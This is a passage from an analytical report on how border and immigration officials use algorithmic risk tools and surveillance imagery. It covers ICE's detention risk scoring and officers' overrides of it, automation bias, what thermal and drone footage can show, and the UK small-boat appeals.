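This tool would be useful, because searching the travellers it flags would find contraband about 14 times as often as searching at random, which would find it 1% of the time. But about six in seven flags would still be wrong, because the base rate, the share of all travellers who carry contraband, is low. With 99 honest travellers for every carrier, a small error rate among the honest ones produces far more false flags than correct ones, even if the tool catches most carriers. If only 10 in 10,000 travellers carried contraband, the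 same tool would flag eight of them along with about 500 other people, and fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

### What officers learn from flags

An officer at this crossing who checks 100 travellers in a shift would get about six flags, and on average slightly less than one of them would lead to contraband. Any ten flags in a row have about a 22% chance of turning up no contraband, and an officer who has just had such a run could understandably decide that the tool is useless.

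The same officer would learn that searching unflagged travellers is even less worthwhile, because only about one in 470 of them is carrying anything. So officers learn to doubt the flags and also to stop searching anyone who isn't flagged. Both conclusions are reasonable given what officers see, but the 20 unflagged carriers get through because nobody searches them.

Officers can improve on the tool if they question flagged travellers before deciding whom to search. Suppose they clear 60% of the honest travellers and 10% of the carriers. They would then search 270 people and find contraband on 72 of them, a success rate of 27%. If they cleared 60% of both groups, they would search 230 people and find 32 carriers, and the rate would still be 14%. Officers override many flags in both cases, but they tell right flags from wrong ones only in the first.

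### The results an agency never sees

If officers search only flagged people, the agency's records will show 80 finds, 495 fruitless searches and 9,425 unsearched people who may or may not have been carrying anything. An analyst who counts only the known carriers will conclude that the tool caught all 80 of them.

The gap gets worse if engineers use these records to train the next version. Suppose the 20 missed carriers were all retired couples in camper vans, and the engineers label everyone who drove through unsearched as honest. The training data would then include 20 smugglers labelled as honest travellers. The new version would rate such couples as even safer, officers would search even fewer of them, and the next records would seem to confirm the rating. Overrides leave a similar gap, because an officer who releases a flagged driver without a search never finds out whether the flag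 was right.

An agency could estimate what the tool misses by searching unflagged travellers at random. At the invented crossing, however, 1,000 such searches would find about two carriers on average, with roughly a one in ten chance of finding none. The agency would have to keep searching for a long time, and annoy many honest people, to get a decent estimate.

### ICE's detention tool

The most detailed record of officers accepting and rejecting a tool's advice comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports people. Its Risk Classification Assessment recommends whether to detain people during their immigration cases. This is the tool used in the Baltimore cases that Dekkers and colleagues counted.

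The detention officers who use ICE's tool work from files and interviews, and have far more time than an inspector in a car lane. They predict whether someone will abscond or commit a crime, whereas an inspector is trying to find out what a car is carrying now. But some of the people they assess come to them from the Border Patrol, and ICE makes officers record whether they agree with the tool, which few agencies seem to do.

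Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed the scoring from documents they obtained through more than six years of requests and litigation. An officer first asks about vulnerabilities such as serious illness or pregnancy, and the software checks whether the law requires detention. It then calculates one score for danger to the public and another for flight risk. The danger score comes mostly from criminal records. In the version ICE used in 2013, a drink-driving charge added 7 points, as many as a charge of intentional homicide, and a total of 5 was enough for a medium rating. The flight risk score depends largely on the interview. Having a spouse or child with US citizenship lowered it by 2 points, and having no stable address raised it by 2.

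People with low ratings on both scores got a recommendation of release. High ratings generally led to a recommendation of detention, and the tool left many middling cases to a supervisor. The officer then agreed or gave reasons for disagreeing, and the supervisor made the final decision. Evans and Koulish give these national shares for early 2013, soon after ICE had introduced the tool across the country:

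| Outcome | Tool's recommendation | Supervisor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detain, with bond available | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Left to the supervisor | 20% | n/a |

Evans and Koulish emphasise how far supervisors leaned towards detention without bond, and the table supports them. But the tool was not lenient either. Supervisors released about 12 times as many people as it recommended releasing, presumably mostly from the fifth of cases it had left open.

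At that point supervisors were overriding 25% of recommendations. Most often, they refused bond that the tool had allowed in fast-track deportation cases. The second most common reason was drink-driving, and supervisors refused bond that the tool had recommended in roughly 30% of cases with a drink-driving charge or conviction. Some field offices never offered bond to anyone with such a record, so many of these overrides reflected an office rule and are weak evidence of whether anyone had spotted an error in the individual case.

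### Fewer overrides after ICE changed the scores

In January 2014 ICE rewrote the scoring instead of telling those offices to follow the tool, and explained in a memo to field offices that the changes would bring the tool closer to the decisions staff were already making. Evans and Koulish show the effect on someone with a single recent charge of drug possession. In 2013 the tool could rate that person a low danger and recommend release. ICE then moved possession into a more serious category and lowered the ceiling for a low rating from 4 points to 3. The tool no longer recommended release, even though the person was no more dangerous than before.

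The override rate fell from nearly 22% in the tool's first year to 7.6% after the 2014 changes, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, which took the figures from a 2015 government review. A good part of the fall probably came from ICE changing the tool to suit its staff, so it doesn't necessarily show that officers had learned to trust the tool or had stopped thinking for themselves.

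In February 2015 ICE changed the tool again to match the government's enforcement priorities. Arriving in the country after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points to a person's flight risk score, and 9 points were enough for a high rating. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone.

Evans and Koulish found no sign in the documents that ICE ever adjusted the scores based on who had absconded or reoffended. Feedback is harder to get from detention than from searches. After a search, an officer knows whether the flag was right, but someone in detention can't miss a court hearing, so ICE never learns whether it needed to detain them. It could still have checked whether, among the people it released, those with low ratings turned up for hearings more often.

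### Officers disagreed mostly with low ratings

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016. Under the version of the risk tool used in the year after the 2012 election, officers disagreed with the tool in 32.6% of cases rated a low danger to the public and 17.8% of those rated high. Under the version used from May 2015 to October 2016, they disagreed in 20.3% of low-rated cases and 1.7% of high-rated ones.

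It looks as if officers wanted to be tougher than the tool, and Koulish and Calvo attribute part of the difference to "punitive bias". They estimate this bias by calculating how much of the gap the recorded features of the cases can explain and treating the rest as bias. For the later version, 9.9 of the 18.6 percentage points were left unexplained. But the unexplained part could also include things an officer noticed in the interview that were never entered in the database. The gap also wouldn't prove bias if the tool's low ratings were wrong more often than its high ones, and nobody can tell whether they were without follow-up data.

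Their evidence on timing is more persuasive. Officers' overall rate of disagreement rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, even though ICE did not change the scoring in that period. The mix of cases also changed, which explains some of the rise. But if officers had only been correcting the tool's mistakes, it's hard to see why they would have disagreed with it more often as an election approached.

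Koulish and Calvo also studied the effect of the officers' union endorsing Donald Trump on 26 September 2016. Over the 44 days they examined, officers disagreed in 26% of the cases with a low danger rating. They disagreed in 43.5% on the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the next day. An average day had only about 115 such cases, so the daily figures are noisy, and the jump only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. The jump is striking, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the longer rise.

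### When the tool stopped recommending release

In early 2017 the new administration told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, tracked the effect in ICE's New York office. In February, supervisors there overrode the tool in about 15% of the cases it rated a low danger to the public, and by May in almost 40%. On 5 June ICE changed the software so that it could no longer recommend releasing anyone, and the override rate dropped quickly.

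The Intercept (2020) later reported that the New York office had departed from the tool's recommendations less than 1% of the time since 2017, presumably counting from after the June change. The article, which covered a lawsuit over the practice, called it an "algorithmic rubber stamp". The figure suggests that nobody was weighing individual cases, but it is poor evidence that officers were deferring to a computer, because they had often rejected the tool's recommendations until ICE changed them to match what officers were already doing.

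Even so, the software did affect decisions. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares ICE decisions just before and just after the June change. The people whom officers arrest and the political mood rarely change overnight, so a sudden change in decisions on that date probably comes from the software. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. ICE had also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and the tool now recommended detention more than nine times in ten.

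Officers did not make up for this by overriding the tool. They disagreed with its recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule an officer who wanted to release someone.

Hausman reports that before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time, and recommendations to detain almost never. Since they rejected most advice to release, it seems surprising that removing it had such a large effect. A likely explanation is that the advice made release easier to justify for officers who already wanted to release someone. Without it, they had to write down reasons and persuade a supervisor, and many people whom ICE would have released in May stayed in detention in June.

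This differs from simple automation bias, because officers readily rejected advice they thought too soft. Hausman suggests that their lack of independence may matter, because ICE officers, unlike judges, answer to supervisors. He found no other setting in which officials virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain. In one study of criminal bail, judges overrode more than half of such recommendations. Border officers are closer to ICE officers than to judges in how independent they are, so many would probably go along if an agency changed the default on their screens.

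ICE's spokesman confirmed the removal of the "release" option in 2018 and pointed out that staff could still override the tool, according to Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool* (2018). The article goes too far in concluding that the software "no longer does anything at all" and that the change made detentions triple. The change had an effect, since it halved releases from 10% to 5%, but that could only raise the share of people detained from 90% to 95%. According to Evans and Koulish, the tripling was among people with no criminal history, and ICE had begun arresting many more of them.

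A later audit shows how paperwork can also encourage officers to detain people. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people for whom the tool recommended detention, or about 3.5%. The auditors sampled 266 of these releases and found that staff had not properly justified 190 of them. The audit itself, *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used*, recommends a formal policy on recording reasons, especially for decisions that depart from the tool's advice. Such a policy would make it easier to check whether overrides are sensible, but it would also mean more work for an officer who wants to release someone than for one who accepts a recommendation to detain.

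### An error that officers did not catch

An officer can disagree with a recommendation without noticing that the tool has made a mistake. Evans and Koulish found a serious mistake that seems to have gone unnoticed. The software treated a conviction for violating a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention. Congress had made that offence grounds for deportation but had left it off the list of offences that require detention. Evans and Koulish think the error may have denied thousands of people the chance of bond.

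An officer could have caught the error only by knowing the statute better than the people who wrote the software's rules. The screen would have listed detention as required by law, so an officer would probably not have questioned it. ICE also withheld the tool's results from detainees, their lawyers and immigration judges, who would have had the most reason to look for the error.

In other cases the rules required officers to disregard what they had learned. One training exercise described a man with gang tattoos who had belonged to a gang in his teens but had since distanced himself to help support his siblings. The officer in the exercise accepted this account, but the manual still required trainees to score him as affiliated with a gang, with the same points as an active member. The officer could record a different judgement in a comment to the supervisor, but the comment did not affect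 the score.

### Call screeners who saw faulty scores

Staff at a child-abuse hotline did better. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool in August 2016 to help them decide which calls to investigate. It scored each case from 1 to 20, based on records of earlier welfare cases, criminal justice, health and other matters. The county later discovered that some of the data had reached the software as zeros because of a glitch, so staff had seen some scores that were too high or too low.

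De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what staff did. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when it had displayed a wrong score. This held even for the highest-risk cases, where the tool labelled an investigation "mandatory" and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline one.

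The result doesn't quite show that staff recognised the wrong scores as wrong. Someone who never looked at the screen and judged each call on what the caller said would also agree with correct scores more often than with wrong ones. But screening decisions changed markedly after the tool was introduced, so staff as a group weren't ignoring it. They seem to have used the score alongside what they already knew. Most of the errors were small, which may also have helped.

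The call screeners had the caller's account of what was happening and could look up the family's records. Many border officers lack these advantages, and an officer in a car lane has little time to question people or check records. The study probably applies better to analysts in a targeting centre, who look through a passenger's records but can't ask the passenger anything.

Judges in Maryland received some sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that these judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent crimes, but to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. ICE officers tended to do the opposite. Whether people resisted a recommendation seems to have depended partly on whether it was lenient or harsh, so an agency can't assume that officers who catch one kind of error will also catch the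 other.

### Time pressure and visible mistakes

Much of the experimental research on automation bias comes from cockpits, medical diagnosis and the control of industrial equipment. De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed this work in 2020 and reported that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on a tool, while having to answer for their decisions makes them rely on it less. They contrast automation bias with "algorithm aversion", the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. In experiments, people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, but giving them some control over it could counter this.

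Both tendencies could affect border officers. They work quickly, which should make them more likely to follow a flag, but at the invented crossing they would also see six out of seven flags turn out to be wrong. Cockpit studies can't show which effect is stronger at a border booth, and that may depend on how busy the booth is.

The kind of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where the answer could in principle be discovered now, and algorithm aversion in predictions of what people will do later, such as whether a defendant will return to court. ICE's tool makes predictions of that second kind. But whether a car contains drugs or a traveller is the person in the passport photo is a question about the present. This is a reason to worry more about automation bias at a crossing than the ICE evidence alone would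 suggest.

Guards could be especially likely to follow the software's errors in face matching, because at an electronic gate they often look at a face that the software has already accepted or rejected. An agency could test this by showing guards the same pairs of faces with a correct answer from the software, a wrong answer or no answer. If guards accepted more impostors after a wrong "match" than after no answer, the software would be making their judgement worse in the cases where the agency most needs it. The agency could then ask guards to record their own view before they see the result, though that would slow the queue and reduce the time the gates save.

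### Judges who ignored a tool and police who feared to

Officials sometimes barely look at risk scores. Since July 2020, courts in Pennsylvania have had a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials about it. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, and one called it "a non-thing".

Pruss doesn't think this came from a general distrust of algorithms, since even judges who strongly supported risk assessment disliked this version. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed the most controversial parts, including the detailed risk information that an earlier version showed to judges. That left a small box that read "Additional Information", a suggestion to order a background report, if the defendant's risk was low or high, and "NA" if it was in between. Judges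 in some counties routinely ordered these reports anyway, while others rarely did. Many judges had also learned little about the tool.

Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk to her, and she thinks they probably knew more about such tools than most. If so, judges in general may be even more indifferent to the tool than those she interviewed. In its own first analysis, the commission also found that the tool had made no difference to sentencing.

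A flag that only prompts an officer to take a closer look is much like that box. Officers who don't know why it appeared have little reason to value it, and the Dutch officers who waved flagged cars through could see more from the roadside than the Amigo-boras cameras could. But a judge can ignore the box without consequences, and the officers at Cornwall could not do the same with a computer's referral, whatever they thought of it.

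Police in one English force had more information about their scores and more reason to check them. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven officers there in 2018. Their software multiplied a person's estimated risk of reoffending by a harm score, which added up set values for past offences, such as 100 for a murder and 40 for a burglary. Three burglaries therefore counted for more than one murder, so an officer would have good reason to look beyond the total. Officers could do so because the system showed the parts of the score, gave access to the case files and included a spreadsheet explaining the calculation.

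The officers questioned the scores and weighed them against other priorities. But they also feared that if someone with a high score went on to commit a serious crime, their superiors would blame them for not having used it. Marciniak chose his interviewees from a list of the system's keenest users, so they may have been more willing than their colleagues to work with the scores and better at spotting problems. They were also deciding which people to focus on over time, without the pressure of a queue. Officers at a border post would probably share the fear of blame, but they would not have time to open a spreadsheet.

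### Following the advice for some people only

Selective adherence, or taking a tool's advice mainly when it fits one's beliefs, is especially worrying when those beliefs concern race or nationality. Pruss describes earlier research on a tool in Kentucky that was meant to help courts release more defendants before trial. Judges rejected its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool widened the racial gap in releases and did not increase the number of releases overall. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same risk score.

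Both findings come from court records, not controlled experiments, so the judges may have known relevant things about the defendants that the researchers couldn't see. Discretion can also work in the other direction. The Virginia tool would have lengthened sentences for young people if judges had followed it, but they often didn't. Another study found that call screeners' decisions in Allegheny County produced a smaller gap between Black and white children than the algorithm alone would have. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool had not significantly changed such gaps. These two results are compatible because the first compares staff with the software and the second compares staff with their own earlier decisions.

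At a border, selective adherence could make a fair tool produce unfair results. Suppose 1,000 drivers from each of two countries receive the same low score, and officers refer 20 drivers from one country and 60 from the other. An audit of the scores alone would miss this difference. To detect it, the agency would have to link each score to the officer's decision and the driver's nationality. It would then need the search results to judge whether the extra referrals were justified. Hausman could not check for such differences at ICE because the data ICE released did not include race or nationality.

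## What can an officer tell from aerial footage?

An officer watching aerial footage may need to work out whether something is there, whether it is a person, who that person is, and what they intend or need. Which of these matters depends on the decision. A warm spot on the screen may be enough reason to send a patrol, but the officer has to be able to tell a person from a cow to avoid sending one needlessly. Prosecutors who want to charge someone with steering a boat have to know which passenger was at the tiller. A patrol can prepare better if it knows whether the people ahead are trying to escape or need water.

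A sharper camera helps officers detect, recognise and identify people. It helps them much less to judge people's intentions, since even a perfect picture of a man walking north doesn't show why he is walking.

### Six pixels tall

Suppose a thermal camera produces an image 640 pixels wide, the operator has zoomed in to a 2-degree view, and someone is standing 5 km away. From side to side, the image covers

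2 × 5,000 m × tan(1°) ≈ 175 m

so each pixel covers about 27 cm. An adult 1.7 m tall is about six pixels tall in this image, and shoulders 50 cm wide take up slightly less than two pixels.

The best-known yardstick for such images comes from John Johnson, a US Army scientist who tested in the 1950s how well volunteers could make out scale models through night-vision equipment. He measured detail in line pairs, each about two pixels on a modern screen, and looked for the level at which viewers succeeded half the time. *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue* (2023) applies his criteria to aerial thermal cameras and puts the threshold for detecting a target at 0.75 line pairs. The usual thresholds are 4 line pairs for recognising the type of target and 6.4 for identifying it more closely.

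If r is the number of line pairs across the target divided by the threshold, a commonly used formula estimates the chance of success as r^E / (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r. For the adult 5 km away, it gives these results:

| Task | Pixels needed for a 50% chance | Chance, counting width (1.8 pixels) | Chance, counting height (6.2 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is there | 1.5 | 67% | over 99% |
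| Recognise the kind of thing, such as a person or a car | 8 | 1% | 31% |
| Identify it more closely, such as a man or a woman | 13 | under 1% | 10% |

Engineers usually count across the target's narrower side, so the width column gives the standard result and the height column gives an optimistic one. By either measure, the officer would probably notice something but couldn't reliably tell from its shape that it was a person. Johnson's "identification" means much less than knowing who someone is.

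These percentages are rough. Sandia National Laboratories' *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (2015) points out that the criteria no longer reflect current research, and that later models account for weather and the surrounding scene. It also found little testing of how much viewers differ, which matters for an agency that relies on whoever is on shift.

Researchers who use thermal drones to count wildlife use a slightly stricter standard. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) recommends at least 10 pixels across an object or animal to identify it accurately with most thermal cameras. In one of its examples, the camera has to be within 81.5 m of the animal. The long lens in the example above could put 10 pixels across a person's shoulders from about 900 m, but not from 5 km.

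A daylight camera would give a sharper picture, but it still wouldn't show a face at that distance. *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025), a guide from the camera manufacturer Axis, summarises the levels of detail that the current international standard for video surveillance sets for people watching ordinary video. Viewers need 20 pixels per metre to tell whether an object is moving, 80 to tell people, vehicles and animals apart, 500 to confirm that someone is a person they already know, and 1,500 to establish an identity with high certainty. A camera with 3,840 pixels across the same 175 m would provide 22 per metre. To reach 500, the operator would have to zoom in until the view was less than 8 m wide.

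The standard doesn't cover thermal cameras, and Axis warns that it is a simplification. It is about five times as demanding as Johnson's threshold for recognising a person, partly because a viewer at Johnson's threshold succeeds only half the time. But by either measure, footage that is good enough to justify sending a patrol may be useless for identifying who was there.

Operators can zoom in further, but they then see less of the ground. If the operator in the thermal example narrowed the view from 2 degrees to half a degree, the person's shoulders would be about seven pixels wide, close to the threshold for recognition. But the picture would cover only a sixteenth of the area, so if the group split up, the operator would probably lose track of some of its members.

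### Heat, angle and movement

Thermal footage shows differences in temperature, so a person is easy to spot on a cold night but hard to spot on ground as warm as they are. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) notes that no single temperature always indicates a human. The software it describes therefore selects the hottest 1% of pixels, which in its test footage included 95% of the pixels showing the people it was meant to detect. On a desert afternoon, the same rule might select sunlit rocks.

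Detection also depends on the camera angle. From directly above, a standing adult is mostly head and shoulders, so their height doesn't make them easier to detect. The software searches for shapes only 20 to 50 cm across, which is one or two pixels at 27 cm per pixel.

At sea, detection may be enough. *Probabilistic Planning* treats a person in the water as a target measuring 50 by 50 cm and requires only detection, because searchers don't have to know who someone is before they help. Open water also has fewer other warm objects than a field of cattle. Someone must still send help, though, and some sightings lead to no rescue.

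On land, officers use movement and context to make up for missing detail. A warm spot that follows a path, stops and then splits in two is probably not a rock. If four warm shapes are moving along a known smuggling route at 3 a.m., an operator might reasonably report four migrants. But the operator has inferred from the time and place that the shapes are migrants, and a patrol that hears "four migrants" over the radio can't tell which part of the report came from the camera.

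### Norwegian police and a 70-page manual

Norwegian police hoped that live video would reduce this problem. In a one-year trial that began in 2019, 18 officers from three districts trained as drone pilots and used drones in their ordinary work. Police leaders expected the shared images to give a team a common understanding of an incident with less radio talk.

*Seeing as One?* (Lundgaard, 2025) reports on 390 hours of fieldwork with officers, mostly in 2020 and 2021. The drones sometimes helped in the way their supporters had hoped. In one case, a caller's report led police to fear that two groups of young people were about to fight, but the drone showed them filming one another as they rapped and danced. The video corrected a mistaken view of what the young people intended because their behaviour was distinctive and clearly visible.

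Other images were less clear. One pilot photographed a car crash in a hurry because a commander wanted to reopen the road. Several of his pictures mainly showed a vehicle he had wrongly thought was involved, and a fire engine hid most of the debris. He decided the pictures needed a written explanation. Another pilot had been convinced that his aerial pictures of a fatal crash told "the whole story".

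The difficulties grew when officers shared live video. At a protest, two drone specialists who trained together every day worked from a roof and hardly needed to speak. The commander, who was less used to drones, asked them to search places that are hard to see from above and needed help understanding the video.

The trial was meant to reduce talk, but it led the police to write a 70-page manual on how to talk about drone footage. The manual, released in 2022, covers how to describe people, vehicles, places and directions of movement so that colleagues don't misunderstand. New pilots now receive more training in this.

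Lundgaard doesn't measure how often officers disagreed about an image, or whether the manual has helped. But the change of plan is good evidence that the images weren't enough, since the people who wrote the manual worked with drones and had good reason to want the images to be enough.

### What Swiss officers pay attention to

Flying a drone also gives an officer more to think about. *Policing with the drone* (Klauser, 2022) draws on ten long interviews with police in the Swiss canton of Neuchâtel and on observations of their training sessions and flights. Officers who had mostly been concerned with the ground now had to think about the air as well. They worried about wind, battery life and other people's drones. The law required them to keep their drone in sight, so when they searched a forest they had to keep moving along the ground while looking up.

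They also learned where a drone can't help. One officer explained that if he flew at 20 m over a road with overhanging trees, he would see nothing beneath them. The same was true of bridges.

An officer from the traffic unit said that aerial pictures of an accident show the situation "truly as it is", while one from the tactical unit said that "you can't recognize much with a drone". They may both be right, because crashed cars stay still and measuring the distance between them doesn't require recognising faces. The tactical officer's remark is weak evidence about current cameras, since he made it in 2016 while playing down public fears about privacy.

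Another officer said that drones make a distinctive noise, so people know when the police are flying one. This could make behaviour harder to interpret, because someone who runs when a drone arrives may be fleeing arrest or may just be frightened of the drone.

Both studies concern police, not border guards. Neuchâtel's officers flew small drones within sight, whereas a border agency's sensor operator may watch people from kilometres away. The Norwegian findings about misunderstanding probably apply at least as strongly at a border, where the patrol may get only a spoken description.

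### Footage in court

Lawyers may still be arguing over what drone footage shows years after a crossing. In *Intersecting social identity and drone use in humanitarian contexts*, Kordoni, Levine and colleagues (2025) examined 11 completed asylum or deportation cases from 2015 to 2021 that involved drone footage, along with two appeals. Seven cases concerned the UK, one concerned Ireland and three concerned other European countries. They analysed the language in the court documents to see how each side portrayed the people who had crossed.

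Defence lawyers presented the defendants as victims who had fled danger and cooperated with the authorities, while prosecutors presented them as traffickers who had broken the law and put others at risk. Both sides used footage to support their accounts. In two cases the defence used it to confirm the route and means of travel that someone had described, and prosecutors showed clips of defendants driving boats.

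Prosecutors also used footage as evidence of what people felt. Kordoni and colleagues report at least four cases in which prosecutors pointed to negative reactions when rescuers arrived. In one, prosecutors argued that the people on a boat "did not seem pleased or relieved", and took this to mean that they had not wanted help. Defence lawyers rarely used footage to show fear or distress.

Kordoni and colleagues call this "psychologising" the footage. They object that trauma can affect how people behave during a rescue and that a visible reaction doesn't prove criminal intent. They want courts to ask who flew the drone, how long the clip is and why someone chose it, and to let the people shown in it challenge what others read into it. The team that operated the drone was not named in any of the cases they studied.

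These proposals are sensible, but the study covers only a few cases, all chosen because they involved drones, so it can't show how often footage changes a verdict. Prosecutors are also supposed to argue for a conviction, so it is no surprise that they used the footage to do so.

### Who was steering?

The line about passengers who did not seem pleased comes from one of four English prosecutions that the Court of Appeal considered in *Small Boat Appeals* (2021). Each defendant had steered an inflatable boat towards England at some point, but a picture of someone at the tiller leaves out much of what happened in these cases.

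In Mohamoud Al Anzi's case, UK Border Force photographs showed another man steering while Al Anzi sat in the bottom of the boat. French photographs taken earlier in the crossing showed Al Anzi steering. Someone who saw only one set would have had the wrong idea of who drove the boat.

Samyar Bani's case depended partly on when he steered the boat and for how long. Officers watched him steer for about two minutes. He said he had held the tiller for about ten seconds, after another man had turned off the engine and the coastguard had ordered the boat to come closer. If that is true, a clip of only the interception would have made him look like the pilot when he was a passenger.

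Fariboz Rakei admitted steering the boat but said armed smugglers had hit him and forced him to do it. The jury rejected this defence. Aerial footage of the crossing could not have shown whether he was threatened, because he said the threats took place on the French coast. In Ghodratallah Zadeh's case, aerial footage supported his admission that he had steered. He said he had done so three or four times and that others had taken turns.

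Footage was still useful to prosecutors. The BBC's *Channel people smuggler jailed after being filmed by drone* reports that Al Anzi was sentenced to two years and seven months after a government drone filmed him steering a boat with 20 other people aboard in July 2020. The video is good evidence that he steered, but it could not show whether he had organised the trip or was steering in exchange for his passage, as he first told police.

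### Did the passengers look relieved?

Bani told the jury that he and the others had waved to attract attention and were relieved to see the coastguard. Prosecutors said the footage clearly showed that the passengers were neither pleased nor relieved, and that nobody had tried to summon help. Bani said that the authorities had filmed the boat for ten minutes but that the court saw only a short clip. If he was right, the waving might have happened before the clip began.

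Kordoni and colleagues describe the footage of Bani's boat as drone footage, but the Court of Appeal refers only to "footage of the interception". Bani crossed the Channel on 1 June 2019, and Dearden (2021), in *Home Office triggered unlawful prosecutions by hunting down asylum seekers*, reports that the government hired a company in November 2019 to fly drones there. Someone on a ship may well have filmed the boat, although an earlier drone flight is possible.

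The difference matters more for the argument about drones than for the argument about emotions. People can read too much into a face whether the camera is on a deck or in the air, but a viewer can at least see the face from a ship alongside.

### Why the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions

The court found the convictions unsafe because everyone involved had misunderstood the law. It did not find that anyone had misread the footage.

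Prosecutors had charged the four men with helping others to breach immigration law by entering the UK without permission. Under the Immigration Act 1971, however, someone who landed at a port had not yet entered the UK if they stayed in the port's approved area, or if officials then detained them or released them on immigration bail. Passengers whom the Border Force picked up at sea and took to such an area had therefore not entered illegally.

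At Bani's trial, the judge told the jury that the breach occurred when the boat reached UK coastal waters. The prosecution and defence had both accepted this, but it was wrong. The jury should have considered what Bani knew about the passengers' plans. If they meant to land on a beach in case nobody intercepted them, and he knew this or had reasonable cause to believe it, he was guilty even though the Border Force picked them up. If the only plan was for the British authorities to pick them up, and he had no reason to think this impossible, he was not guilty.

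Investigators had not properly looked into this question, and the judges in the three jury trials never put it to the juries. Zadeh had pleaded guilty after his lawyer, who shared the mistaken view, advised him he had no defence. Prosecutors argued that the convictions were safe anyway, partly because of how the passengers looked in Bani's footage. The court replied that the errors were "too fundamental" and did not discuss the footage further.

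On 21 December 2021 the court quashed the convictions of Bani, Al Anzi and Zadeh. It also found Rakei's conviction unsafe but did not formally quash it that day, because prosecutors wanted to try him again. Dearden's report that judges found the men innocent overstates the ruling, since the court said a jury could often infer a plan to land wherever possible.

Kordoni and colleagues attribute the unsafe convictions partly to "improper handling of evidence" and link them to emotional readings of footage, but the judgment doesn't support that link. They also mention a clear warning to jurors against prejudice and emotion. In Rakei's appeal, however, his lawyers complained that the judge had failed to give one, and the court did not rule on that complaint.

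The court said that as drones made interceptions more regular and the number of boats grew, the authorities began prosecutions "without any careful analysis of the law". Dearden reports that immigration officials gave prosecutors footage of "pilots", and that about 20 asylum seekers went to prison for steering boats. Footage of a man at the tiller may have made these cases look simpler than they were, because it seemed to answer the main question. The court did not say this, and it listed other causes, including the complexity of the Act and pressure on the courts during the pandemic.

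### Intention after the judgment

After the court clarified the law, the passengers' intentions mattered more, and some kinds of footage are better evidence of intentions than others. Prosecution guidance issued in July 2021 suggested that people on a boat trying to escape the Border Force, or avoid its help, probably meant to land undetected. Suppose, for illustration, that the people on 30 of every 100 boats plan to land on a beach if nobody stops them. If passengers look unhappy on 60% of those boats and 50% of the others, seeing unhappy faces raises the probability of a planned beach landing from 30% to only 34%. If 40% of those boats and 5% of the others turn away from a patrol ship, seeing a boat turn away raises the probability from 30% to 77%.

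Even a boat's course can mislead an officer about what its passengers intend. Zadeh told police that his fellow passengers had checked their location on their phones as they neared the sea border. The court inferred that they wanted to get beyond the reach of the French authorities so that the British would pick them up. An officer watching from the air would have seen a boat heading for England, just as if its passengers planned to land on a beach.

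A 2022 law covers arriving in the UK as well as entering it, so prosecutors in newer cases have less need to prove where the passengers meant to land. This makes footage of the person steering more useful to them. The footage still can't show whether someone on the beach forced that person to steer.

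## How a sighting becomes a rescue, an interception or nothing

After a camera or sensor detects someone, officials have to decide whether to believe the alert, whether they are dealing with an offence or an emergency, whom to tell and whom to send. A mistake in any of these decisions can mean that nobody comes, even if the picture was good.

An autonomous tower classifies what it has found and sends operators the location and images "for adjudication and response", according to a CBP privacy document. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, quotes the document in *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower*. An operator then has to judge whether the software is right and find an agent who is free and close enough to go.

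A sighting can go out of date before officers act on it. On the day Los Angeles Times (2018) reporters watched tower operators at work, the operators helped with many of the 17 arrests, but one couldn't find another group because it had slipped below a ridgeline.

Operators also can't tell from the label "human" whether someone needs help. It covers both a man walking briskly towards a road and a man who ran out of water two hours ago. Someone in trouble may slow down, fall behind or lie down. Because the towers' radar detects movement, a person who collapses may be less likely to set off an alert than one who is walking steadily. Operators could treat anyone who stops for long in extreme heat as a possible emergency, but people also stop to rest or hide.

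Agents who can see that someone is in danger may be unable to help, or may choose to wait for someone else. Body-camera video obtained by inewsource (2024) shows the 24 minutes before a woman fell to her death from the border fence in San Diego. She screamed for help while Border Patrol agents watched from below and emergency crews struggled to reach her. An agent twice rejected other people's suggestions for getting her down.

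### Deaths near the towers

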